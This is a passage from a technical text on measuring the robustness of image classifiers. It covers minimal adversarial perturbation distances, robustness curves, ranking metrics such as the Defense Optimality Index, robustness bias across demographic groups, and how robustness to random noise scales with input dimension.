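Even in the right units, a mean distance of 0.08 is hard to judge without knowing how far apart the classes are. Fawzi and colleagues compare it with κ, the average distance from an example to the nearest example of another class:

κ = (1/m) Σᵢ min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂, where the minimum is over all j whose true label differs from that of xᵢ

They call a classifier non-robust when its ρ_adv is much smaller than κ. Their images all have length 1, so the raw and relative distances are the same. κ was 0.72 for handwritten fours and fives and 0.39 for photographs of airplanes and automobiles.

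| Classifier | ρ_adv, digits | Share of κ | ρ_adv, photographs | Share of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.08 | 11% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Quadratic SVM | 0.19 | 26% | 0.03 | 8% |
| SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel | 0.32 | 44% | 0.06 | 15% |

The linear SVM's mean distance is twice as large on the digits as on the photographs, but the digits are also nearly twice as far apart, so relative to κ it does about equally badly on both. The Gaussian kernel allows a much more flexible boundary, and on the digits it brings the mean distance to almost half of κ.

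One can expect a mean minimal perturbation of about κ/2 at most. Suppose a classifier correctly labels two examples of different classes that are a distance D apart. The straight line between them must cross the decision boundary, so their minimal perturbations add up to at most D. If the examples form pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours from another class, the mean minimal perturbation of an error-free classifier can't exceed κ/2. Without such pairs the limit is looser, but never above κ.

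In the task with 2 by 2 line images and a = 0.05, every vertical line is √2.04 ≈ 1.428 from every horizontal line, so κ = 1.428 and the limit is 0.714. The quadratic classifier reaches 0.707, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The brightness classifier reaches 0.1, which is 7% of κ.

The value of κ depends on the number of examples, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close neighbour from another class. Fawzi and colleagues used 2,000 training digits but 1,000 training photographs, so their two values of κ aren't strictly comparable.

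Risse and colleagues measured the same nearest distances in six data sets and three norms. In ℓ∞, the smallest was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They conclude that robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 is a reasonable goal for MNIST but impossible for the traffic signs. They write that accuracy and robustness start to conflict at the smallest distance, but by the argument about pairs, the conflict starts at half that distance. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, or about 9/255, which is barely above the 8/255 customarily used for CIFAR-10.

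### The mean is the area under the robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the permitted perturbation size ε. The area under this curve equals the mean distance if inputs the classifier gets wrong are given a distance of zero.

To see why, let Dᵢ be the distance for input i, with Dᵢ = 0 if the classifier mislabels it. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of the n inputs with Dᵢ > ε. Each input adds 1/n to the height of the curve from 0 to Dᵢ and nothing after that, so it contributes a strip of height 1/n and width Dᵢ. Adding up the strips gives

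∫₀^∞ (share of inputs with Dᵢ > ε) dε = (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ

If each misclassified input is given its own distance to the boundary, the mean is the area under a different curve, which shows the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same at each perturbation size. Similarly, the average certified radius is the area under the curve of provably robust accuracy.

### Mean, median or the whole curve

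The mean can rank classifiers differently from robust accuracy, as noted earlier, and also from the median. Suppose two classifiers label the same four inputs correctly. The first has minimal perturbations of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the second has 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 4. The second has the higher mean (1.15 against 1) but the lower median (0.2 against 1).

| Summary | Even classifier | Uneven classifier |
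|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.15 |
| Median | 1 | 0.2 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 25% |

The uneven classifier's curve is at 100% up to ε = 0.2 and at 25% from there to ε = 4, so the area under it is 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.8 = 1.15, and 87% of that comes from a single input.

Real distances are often skewed in this direction, though less severely. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used a verifier and a form of binary search to find ℓ∞ distances for correctly classified inputs on 12 MNIST networks. For 11 of the networks, a statistical test supported a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. The mean of a log-normal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, so the mean is 13% above the median if σ = 0.5 and 65% above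 it if σ = 1.

If the distances are log-normal, their mean and median determine the whole curve. But most of the distributions that Bosman and colleagues found after adversarial training were not log-normal, so this shortcut is unreliable for the networks people most want to compare.

The median better describes a typical input, and one huge distance can't distort it. But it doesn't reflect how close the most vulnerable inputs are to the decision boundary. Changing the even classifier's distances to 0.01, 1, 1 and 1, for example, would leave the median at 1. The mean is the right quantity to compare with theoretical limits such as those of Fawzi and colleagues, which apply to averages.

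If misclassified inputs count as zero, the mean is the area under the robustness curve, and the median is the perturbation size at which the curve falls to 50%. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using these curves instead of measurements at a single size. A curve can also show that training was aimed too narrowly at one size. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the tested size and little further.

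### Inputs without a finite distance

An attack that fails on an input gives no distance to average for that input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that, on some data sets, the fast gradient sign method failed to fool a network on at least some inputs, even with a very large step. Leaving out these failures biases the mean, and counting them as infinite distances makes the mean infinite and therefore useless.

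The median is less affected by failed attacks than the mean. Suppose an attack returns distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for four inputs and fails on a fifth. If we count the failure as larger than any success, the median is 0.8. This is only an upper bound on the true median, because the attack may have missed a boundary near the fifth input. If that input's true distance were 0.1, the median would be 0.6.

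Another option is a capped mean. With a cap of 2, the failure counts as 2 and the mean is 4.8/5 = 0.96, whereas the mean over the successes alone is 0.7. The capped mean is the area under the measured curve between 0 and 2, so readers can interpret it if the paper states the cap and the number of failures.

Verifiers also leave some distances undetermined when they run out of time or memory. Bosman and colleagues found that exact verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. In such cases, one can plot a curve from the verifier's lower bounds and another from an attack's upper bounds. The true curve must lie between them.

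### How uncertain the number is

The mean distance over a sample of n inputs has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the distances. If s is as large as the mean, which is plausible for skewed distances, a 95% confidence interval is about ±6% of the mean with 1,000 images and ±25% with 64, the number Szegedy and colleagues used for AlexNet. For a median, one can draw many new samples from the measured distances, with replacement, and see how much the median varies. Neither method accounts for the attack's own error.

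A comparison of two networks should use the same inputs for both and take the difference in distance for each input. Bosman and colleagues found that an image's distances on different networks were strongly correlated, though less so for test images than for training images. If two networks' distances have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, this method makes the confidence interval for the mean difference less than half as wide as it would be with separate samples of the same size.

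These intervals describe one trained network. Comparing training methods also requires accounting for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images that α,β-CROWN could prove robust, out of 100 test images per network, varied far more.

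| ℓ∞ size | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The choice of images does not explain this. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966. They also surveyed 11 papers on provable robustness and found that none gave confidence intervals, although the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

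The mean distance probably varies much less. The average share in the table falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in perturbation size, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.001 in the distances, or 14% of 0.007. When many inputs have distances close to the fixed size being tested, a small shift in those distances changes the share a lot. Still, a 14% shift would be enough to reverse many published comparisons, and Le and Cao tested only one small architecture.

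### Rankings that depend on the perturbation size

Risse and colleagues examined 22 adversarial robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for only one perturbation size. To show what this can hide, Risse and colleagues measured the robust error of published CIFAR-10 networks with a PGD attack at three ℓ∞ sizes, all within the range that papers normally use.

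| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Large margins with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Large margins in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error of the four at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. Measuring at a few more sizes does not fully solve the problem that the ranking depends on size. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of sizes that don't overlap, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every size on the first list and the other is more robust at every size on the second. The two classifiers' robustness curves can therefore cross any number of times.

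The rankings of more recent models are also unstable. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across ten ℓ2 perturbation sizes under AutoAttack. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. Some of this movement may be noise, because at sizes where most models' accuracy is close to zero, a few images out of 1,000 can change a model's rank by several places.

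Other changes in rank are too large for that. One model, trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranks 14th in ℓ2 robust accuracy at the customary perturbation size of 0.5, with 62.2%, but third by mean distance. A model trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranks sixth at 0.5, with 70.1%, but its mean distance is 21% smaller than that of the ℓ1-trained model.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues introduced the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a perturbation size. They first compute each model's distances with their largest attack ensemble, then take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves on each input. These largest distances define the "defense frontier", the robustness curve of an imaginary model that matches the best one on each input. A model's index is the area under its own robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier.

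Both areas run from zero to the size at which the frontier reaches zero, which is the largest distance in the whole pool. Every model's curve has also reached zero by then, so nothing is cut off, and each area is a mean distance. With dᵢ(f) for the distance of input i on model f, and zero for misclassified inputs,

index of f = mean of dᵢ(f) / mean of max_g dᵢ(g)

where the maximum is over all models g in the pool. The denominator is the same for every model, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by mean distance.

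For the even and uneven classifiers, the largest distances on the four inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.75. The index is 1/1.75 = 57% for the even classifier and 1.15/1.75 = 66% for the uneven one. A third classifier might mislabel the first three inputs but have a distance of 10 on the last. Adding it raises the mean of the largest distances to 3.25 and lowers the first two scores to 31% and 35%. The third classifier scores highest, at 77%, despite its three errors.

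The index does not require choosing ε, but like the mean, it is sensitive to a few large distances. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is more robust at small or large perturbations, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

Attacks can only overestimate distances, so a denominator that takes the largest value over many models favours the worst overestimates. If an attack misses a nearby boundary on one model, that model's score rises and every other model's score may fall. The other models stay in the same order, but if their scores fall, a given score corresponds to a larger distance than before.

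The scores hardly changed when the attack used more queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and data set, the order of the models was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. However, the published scores have no confidence intervals to show sampling error. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm, the models in sixth, seventh and eighth place score 60.5%, 60.4% and 59.5% on 1,000 images, which is too close to treat their order as settled.

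The index also does not specify which norm to use, and the choice can change a model's rank. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest score in ℓ∞ ranks 16th of 20 in ℓ2. The ℓ1-trained model ranks among the top three in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th in ℓ∞.

### Differences between groups

The overall mean weights each group of inputs by its size, so a small group has little effect on it. If 90% of inputs have a mean distance of 1.0 and the remaining 10% have a mean of 0.2, the overall mean is 0.92.

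Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call such a difference "robustness bias". For each group, they plot the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that lie more than τ from the boundary, as τ increases. A group's score is the relative difference between the area under its curve and the area for all other inputs. Since each area is a mean distance, the small group in the example scores (0.2 − 1.0)/1.0 = −80%. Misclassified inputs count as zero distance, so a group can also score badly because the classifier makes more mistakes on it.

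Nanda and colleagues tested five common network architectures on five image-classification tasks and grouped the images by class and, where possible, by gender and race. On one data set, UTKFace, the networks had to predict a person's age group from a photograph of their face. On every architecture, images of people labelled Black and of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust than the rest, while images of people labelled Asian and of children under 15 were more robust. Images of some other age groups were more robust on some networks and less robust on others. The researchers conclude that both the data and the trained model contribute to the bias. They also stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, which they used only to show that the bias exists.

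Classes differ for digits as well as for faces. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the distance distributions of the ten digits in MNIST classifiers and found significant differences in most cases.

Attack errors can reverse small differences between groups. Nanda and colleagues checked 151 groups for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose distances have an exact formula. The scores from DeepFool and from Carlini and Wagner's attack each had the same sign as the exact scores in 125 of them. On the neural networks, where no exact values were available, the two attacks agreed on the sign in 94% of cases.

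Two groups can also have equal mean distances without being equally protected. Suppose the even and uneven sets of distances belonged to two groups of people. The uneven group would have the higher mean, but a perturbation of just over 0.2 would change the label for three-quarters of its members and for no one in the even group. For this reason, Nanda and colleagues call a classifier unbiased only if, for every value of τ, the share of correctly classified inputs with distances greater than τ is about the same in every group.

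## Measuring robustness to random noise

When random noise is larger than Δ(x), the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, one draw may change the predicted label while another of the same size does not. Random noise therefore has no equivalent smallest size, so a measure of robustness to it must specify the type of noise and how often the label may change. Four such measures are in common use.

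### Four quantities

Fawzi and colleagues draw the noise n uniformly from a sphere of radius η, so every draw has the same length and only its direction is random. Their measure for an input x is

Δ_unif,ε(x) = the largest η for which x + n has a different predicted label from x in at most a share ε of draws

Here ε is a fraction of the random draws, not a perturbation size. The average of Δ_unif,ε(x) over the data is ρ_unif,ε, which, like ρ_adv, does not use the true labels. Δ_unif,ε(x) is never smaller than Δ(x), because no perturbation shorter than Δ(x) changes the predicted label.

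Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, pick a random unit vector v and measure the distance from x to the decision boundary along v, which is the smallest |t| for which x + tv has a different predicted label from x. This measure needs no ε, but it depends on which v is drawn.

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of an input x. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) record the σ at which the error rate on noisy copies of x reaches a set level, such as 1%. They count errors against the true label and assign a σ of zero to an input that is misclassified without noise.

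The fourth quantity is accuracy at a fixed noise level, the counterpart of robust accuracy. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 models on seven data sets by their probability of a correct prediction under random perturbations.

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Largest sphere radius at share ε | How much noise can this input take if a few label changes are acceptable? |
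| Distance along one random direction | How far away is the boundary in a typical direction? |
| Gaussian σ at a set error rate | How strong can the noise be before errors become that common? |
| Accuracy at a fixed noise level | How often is the classifier right in noise of a known strength? |

The first two definitions are closely related for a linear classifier. In the earlier two-dimensional example, x is 4 away from a straight boundary. A circle of radius 4.002 around x has 1% of its circumference beyond the boundary, and a circle of radius 5.66 has 25%. The median distance along a random direction is also 5.66. In general, the radius at share ε is the distance within which a share 2ε of random directions reach the boundary. The share doubles because distance along a direction is measured both ways along a line through x, and the line crosses the boundary on only one side. With thousands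 of coordinates, the median distance along a random direction is about 3.4 times the radius at ε = 1%, so papers that use different definitions can report very different numbers for the same classifier.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions has a length close to σ√d, so it is easy to convert to a radius. For σ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the length is about 5.54 and varies by only about 1% from draw to draw.

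Accuracy under noise can't be converted to a failure rate for each input without more information. An accuracy of 95% could mean that every input fails in 5% of noise draws, or that 5% of inputs fail in every draw and the rest never do. If the allowed failure rate ε is 1%, the first classifier exceeds it on every input and the second on 5% of inputs.

### Estimating the radius from samples

Fawzi and colleagues estimate Δ_unif,ε(x) with 500 noise samples per radius and ε = 0.01:

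1. Draw 500 points from the sphere of radius η. One way is to draw d standard normal numbers for each point, divide them by their length and multiply by η.
2. Add each point to x and count how often the predicted label changes.
3. Accept the radius if the label changes at most five times, and search along η for the largest accepted radius.
4. Repeat for every input and average the results.

The procedure needs only the classifier's output, so gradient masking does not affect it. Its main error comes from sampling. At a radius where the true share is 1%, the expected count is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A radius with a true share of 2% is accepted about one time in 15.

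The radius is more accurate than the share. For a linear classifier with many coordinates, an error of one standard deviation in the count changes the radius by only 6% to 8%. These errors go in both directions, so they largely cancel in the mean, whereas an attack's errors all make the distance too large. However, a search that tries many radii and keeps the largest one accepted is biased upward, because each radius tried is another chance to accept one that is too large. Reusing the same 500 directions at every radius avoids this bias for a linear classifier, since the count then cannot fall as the radius grows.

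If none of n random noise samples changes the label, the true share of noise that changes it is probably below 3/n, because a share of 3/n would give no changes only about 5% of the time. With 500 samples, this bound is 0.6%. At the same 5% level, ruling out a share of 1% takes 299 samples without a change, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. No number of such samples proves a lower bound on Δ(x), because the region where the label changes may be too small for random samples to hit.

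Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use binary search to look for the largest radius that passes a hypothesis test. They draw noise uniformly from an ℓp ball of each radius they test, and count an error when the network's prediction differs from the true label. They stop sampling once the remaining draws can't change the test's result.

Binary search relies on the assumption that errors become more common as the radius grows, which Huang and colleagues say is usually true but unproved. The assumption fails for some misclassified images. RegNetX, one of their CIFAR-10 networks, mislabels these images but correctly labels more than 99% of their noisy copies.

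The test's guarantee is also weaker than stated. The test is supposed to accept a radius with too many errors at most once in 1,000 tries, but its formula uses p(1 − p) instead of √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. At ε = 1%, the published algorithm draws 891 points and accepts up to seven errors, so it would accept a radius with exactly 1% errors about one time in three. The radii should still be roughly right, since seven errors in 891 is close to 1%.

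The table gives Huang and colleagues' mean ℓ∞ radii for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, with pixels from 0 to 255.

| Network | ε = 1% | ε = 15% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.5 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| RegNetX | 52.9 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 41.2 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
| DPN92 | 34.4 | 54.9 | 59.8 |

ResNet18's radius is 73% larger than DPN92's at ε = 1% but only 23% larger at ε = 20%, so the measured gap between two networks depends on ε. DenseNet121's radius drops between the last two columns. Allowing more errors can't reduce the largest acceptable radius, so the drop must come from the search or from averaging over different images.

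### Noise and attacks on the same classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness for SVMs on the digits and photographs described earlier, where every image has length 1.

| Classifier | ρ_adv, digits | Noise radius, digits | ρ_adv, photographs | Noise radius, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic SVM | 0.19 | 2.15 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
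| Cubic SVM | 0.24 | 2.51 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

The linear SVM tolerates random noise with almost the same length as the image, but a well-chosen perturbation can change its prediction with only 8% of that length on the digits and 4% on the photographs. The noise radius is about 12 times ρ_adv on the digits and 24 times on the photographs, which have about four times as many coordinates. For a linear classifier, this ratio grows with the square root of the number of coordinates.

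The two measures rank the three classifiers in the same order on the digits, and the quadratic SVM ranks last by both on the photographs. But they lead to different conclusions about whether a classifier is robust in absolute terms. On both tasks, the linear SVM's noise radius is larger than κ, the average distance to the nearest image of the other class, while its ρ_adv is only about a tenth of κ.

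### Clipping and infinite values

Fawzi and colleagues let noisy pixels take any value, but many image pipelines clip them to the valid range, which makes the noise smaller than intended. On a black pixel, clipping removes the half of Gaussian changes that are negative. If every pixel is pure black or white, as most are in MNIST, the squared length of the noise falls by half and its length by 29%. A mid-grey photograph loses almost none of the noise at σ = 0.1, so the same σ adds different amounts of noise to different images.

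Multiplying the noise by a constant before clipping doesn't quite solve this, because clipping removes more from larger noise. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) gives an exact method for finding the multiplier that yields the intended size after clipping, for any p-norm. If noise is clipped without such a correction, its length after clipping is the number to compare with Δ(x).

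Some classifiers have an infinite noise radius for certain inputs. Fawzi and colleagues report no noise figures for SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, because these often assign one class to small pockets and the other class to all the space around them. Large random noise almost never moves an input from the surrounding space into a pocket. The radius can also be infinite because of the choice of ε. Noise of any size changes a two-class linear classifier's label in fewer than half of all draws, so any ε of 50% or more gives an infinite radius.

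Clipping is another reason a classifier may have no finite radius, because it limits how large the noise can get. On a black-and-white MNIST image, even extreme Gaussian noise flips only about half of the 784 pixels, so its length after clipping is about 20, and the classifier may still give the same label.

Definitions can also differ on when the value is infinite. Franceschi and colleagues use the smallest noise scale at which the share of label changes reaches ε, whereas Fawzi and colleagues use the largest scale at which that share stays within ε. If the label changes only at distances between 2 and 3 from x, the first definition gives about 2 and the second gives infinity. The two definitions give the same value for a linear classifier.

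### Types of noise

Gaussian noise and uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball both change every coordinate a little. In the ℓ∞ case, each coordinate moves by a random amount up to a fixed limit. Franceschi and colleagues use this case to model quantisation, which rounds pixel values to a few levels. In their tests on ImageNet, the network VGG-19 predicted the same label for most photographs even when they were encoded with only 3 bits. They use noise from an ℓ1 ball to model sparse disturbances such as salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

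Radii measured in different norms can't be compared directly. For one ImageNet photograph, Huang and colleagues found radii of hundreds of thousands in ℓ1, thousands in ℓ2 and around ten or twenty in ℓ∞, but these may describe similar amounts of noise. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and moving each by a random amount between −14 and 14 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 3,100.

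Natural corruptions such as blur, pixelation and changes in brightness depend on the image, so they can't be measured by scaling a random direction. Researchers can compute how far a blurred image is from the original, but they usually measure accuracy at a fixed severity. Ford and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence against attacks also test it on ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs.

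### Six models under attack and in noise

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested six models against many attacks and two types of noise. One is an ordinary network, and another turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image. A third gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The fourth is Madry and colleagues' network, adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. The last two use the researchers' own method, ABS, which learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. The second of these also turns every pixel black or white.

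The table gives median distances, with misclassified images counted as zero and failures as infinite. The attack columns use the smallest distance any method found for each image.

| Model | ℓ2, attacks | ℓ2, Gaussian noise | ℓ∞, attacks | Pixels changed, attacks | Pixels changed, salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.08 | 9 | 44 |
| Black-and-white network | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 11 | 44 |
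| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | ∞ | 0.19 | 10 | 161 |
| Madry and colleagues | 1.4 | 5.4 | 0.34 | 4 | 13.5 |
| ABS | 2.3 | 10.9 | 0.23 | 22 | 182.5 |
| Black-and-white ABS | 1.3 | 5.6 | 0.44 | 36 | 158.5 |

The values in the noise columns come from searching for any noisy image that the model gets wrong. They are not values of Δ_unif,ε, which is based on a fixed share of errors.

Madry and colleagues' network ties for second place in ℓ∞ but is by far the worst in salt-and-pepper noise, probably because of how much this noise changes each pixel. Gaussian noise with an ℓ2 length of 5.4 changes pixels by a root mean square of about 0.19, which is within the range the network was trained for. Salt-and-pepper noise can change a pixel by 1. Changing 13.5 pixels by that much gives an ℓ2 length of only 3.7, so this network tolerates less salt-and-pepper noise than Gaussian noise even in the same units.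 The ordinary network tolerates more salt-and-pepper noise (6.6) than Gaussian noise (5.2).

The black-and-white network's worse figure for Gaussian noise is not comparable with the ordinary network's, because Schott and colleagues shrank the perturbations for the black-and-white models afterwards. They restored every pixel that had not crossed the threshold of 0.5 to its original value and moved the others back to the threshold. After this adjustment, a length of 3.4 corresponds to about 46 flipped pixels, close to the 44 under salt-and-pepper noise, so the two types of noise have nearly the same effect on this model.

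The nearest neighbour classifier has an infinite median perturbation size for Gaussian noise, although adversarial attacks succeed at 1.5. Noise moves an image away from all the training images by nearly the same amount. It affects which of two training images is closer only through its component along the line between them, which is a small part of a random vector. Because pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, the noise probably never gets large enough to change the classification of most images.

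Comparison with random noise also showed that one attack had failed. On Madry and colleagues' network, DeepFool had a median ℓ2 distance of 9.0, well above the 5.4 for Gaussian noise. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, had a median of 1.4.

### Measuring the error instead of the label

*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that also works for networks that predict a number. The method adds Gaussian noise to the inputs, scaled to the spread of each numeric input, and computes the mean squared error over the whole data set. The measure, θ, is the smallest value that the error stays below in at least 95% of noise draws. A lower θ means a more robust network. The method needs only the network's outputs.

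For classifiers, Levene and Harris replace the squared error with the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the true class. This score doesn't always track changes in the predicted label. In a two-class task, if the probability of the true class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the score rises from 0.0001 to 0.16 but the label stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label but raises the score only from 0.24 to 0.26. θ therefore can't be converted to a noise radius or compared with ρ_adv. θ also uses the true targets, although Levene and Harris define a second error that compares the network's noisy outputs with its outputs for clean inputs.

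Their robustness curves plot θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ. Unlike a curve of robust accuracy, each curve starts near 1 and rises as the network gets worse. They fit each curve with an S-shaped function that has a lower level, an upper level, a growth rate and a point of steepest growth. Their robustness index compares curves after removing the two levels. The table gives results for five data sets, each with its own network, when noise affects all numeric inputs.

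| Data set | σ at which the error doubles | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The network for cancer deaths has the best index, but its error doubles at the smallest σ. At σ = 0.41, its error is almost 18 times the error without noise. The index doesn't reflect this increase because removing the two levels also removes how far the error rises. The σ at which the error doubles is easier to interpret, but it favours networks that are inaccurate without noise. The MNIST network's Brier score is 0.014 without noise, so even after doubling it is far below the heart disease network's noise-free score of 0.106.

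## Why random noise must be about √d times larger

On handwritten digits, a linear SVM tolerated random noise about 12 times as long as its mean minimal perturbation, and on photographs it tolerated noise about 24 times as long. Both factors follow from the geometry of a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space. The same reasoning applies to neural networks if their boundaries are flat enough.

### Random noise and a flat boundary

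Let x lie at distance Δ from a flat boundary, and let u be the unit vector pointing from x straight towards it. Noise n changes the label only if its component along u, u·n, is at least Δ. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect.

This component is small when the direction is random. Let v be a random vector of length 1, and let the first axis point along u, so that u·v is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each average is 1/d and the typical size of u·v is 1/√d. Noise of length η therefore moves x towards or away from the boundary by only about η/√d, and η has to be about √d·Δ for this distance to reach Δ. For a 32 by 32 colour image, √d is about 55, so a perturbation of length 0.1 in the direction of u moves x about as far along u as typical random noise of length 5.5.

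The exact factor depends on ε, the share of noise draws that may change the label. When d is large, √d·(u·v) behaves like a standard normal number, which exceeds 2.33 in 1% of draws. At ε = 1%, the noise radius is therefore about √d/2.33 times Δ. This factor is 12.0 for the digits, which have 784 coordinates, and 23.8 for the photographs, which have 3,072. Both match the measured values.

A smaller ε reduces the ratio. If only one draw in a million may change the label, 4.75 replaces 2.33, and the ratio for the photographs falls to about 12. At ε = 0 the noise radius equals Δ, because noise that points almost straight at the boundary is rare but possible.

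In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this result that does not rely on d being large. For any linear classifier and any ε below 1/12,

C₁·√d·ρ_adv ≤ ρ_unif,ε ≤ C₂·√d·ρ_adv

where C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε)

In the proof, noise n of length η puts x + n on a sphere around x, and the label changes when the point lands on the cap beyond the boundary. That cap makes up at most 2·exp(−dΔ²/(2η²)) of the sphere. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for η gives C₁·√d·Δ, a radius at which at most a share ε of draws changes the label. A lower bound on the cap's size gives C₂ in the same way. Neither constant depends on x, so the inequality for single inputs also holds for the averages.

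At d = 2,500 and ε = 0.01, √d is 50, C₁ is 0.307 and C₂ is 1.066, so the noise radius is between about 15 and 53 times ρ_adv. The proof also gives a sharper upper constant that depends on d, which lowers the upper bound from 53 to 34. The normal approximation gives a ratio of 21.5. The theorem establishes how the ratio grows with d, but the approximation is better for estimating its value.

The ratio can grow with dimension even when adversarial perturbations stay the same size. In the task with vertical and horizontal lines, Fawzi and colleagues set a to 0.1/√d, which keeps the brightness classifier's ρ_adv at 0.1 for images of every size. Its noise radius grows with the image and is about 2.15 for 50 by 50 pixels, by the normal approximation, so the increase in the ratio here comes entirely from greater tolerance of noise.

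The theorem doesn't cover curved boundaries, but the SVM measurements suggest that some curvature has little effect on the ratio. The ratios for the quadratic and cubic SVMs were about 11 and 10 on the digits, and roughly 24 and 22 on the photographs, close to the linear SVM's 24 there.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

Semi-random noise lies between random noise and an unrestricted attack. The attacker can use only combinations of m randomly drawn directions. With m = 1 the attacker can only move along a random line, and with m = d the attacker can move in any direction.

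For a flat boundary, the attacker can use only the part of u that lies in the subspace. Choose the axes so that the first m of them span the subspace. The squares of u's coordinates average 1/d each, so the first m add up to about m/d, and the usable part of u has length √(m/d). The distance to the boundary within the subspace is therefore about

√(d/m)·Δ

In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues proved how closely this holds. For a single flat boundary and any small δ, the distance within the subspace is between √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ times √(d/m)·Δ with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where

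1/ζ₁ = 1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m

1/ζ₂ = the larger of δ^(2/m)/e and 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))

With L classes, the probability is at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ.

If m = 250 and δ = 0.05, the true distance is between 0.90 and 1.13 times the prediction. The distance along a single random direction is much less predictable, and a better proof couldn't change that, because one random line in 20 reaches a flat boundary within about 0.5√d·Δ and another one in 20 doesn't reach it within 16√d·Δ.

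Because the required perturbation grows only as √(d/m), an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions (m = 0.01d) needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs, the usual size for ImageNet, the constants give a factor between 9.2 and 11.0 with about 95% probability. If the smallest perturbation is far below what people notice, one ten times as large may still be hard to see.

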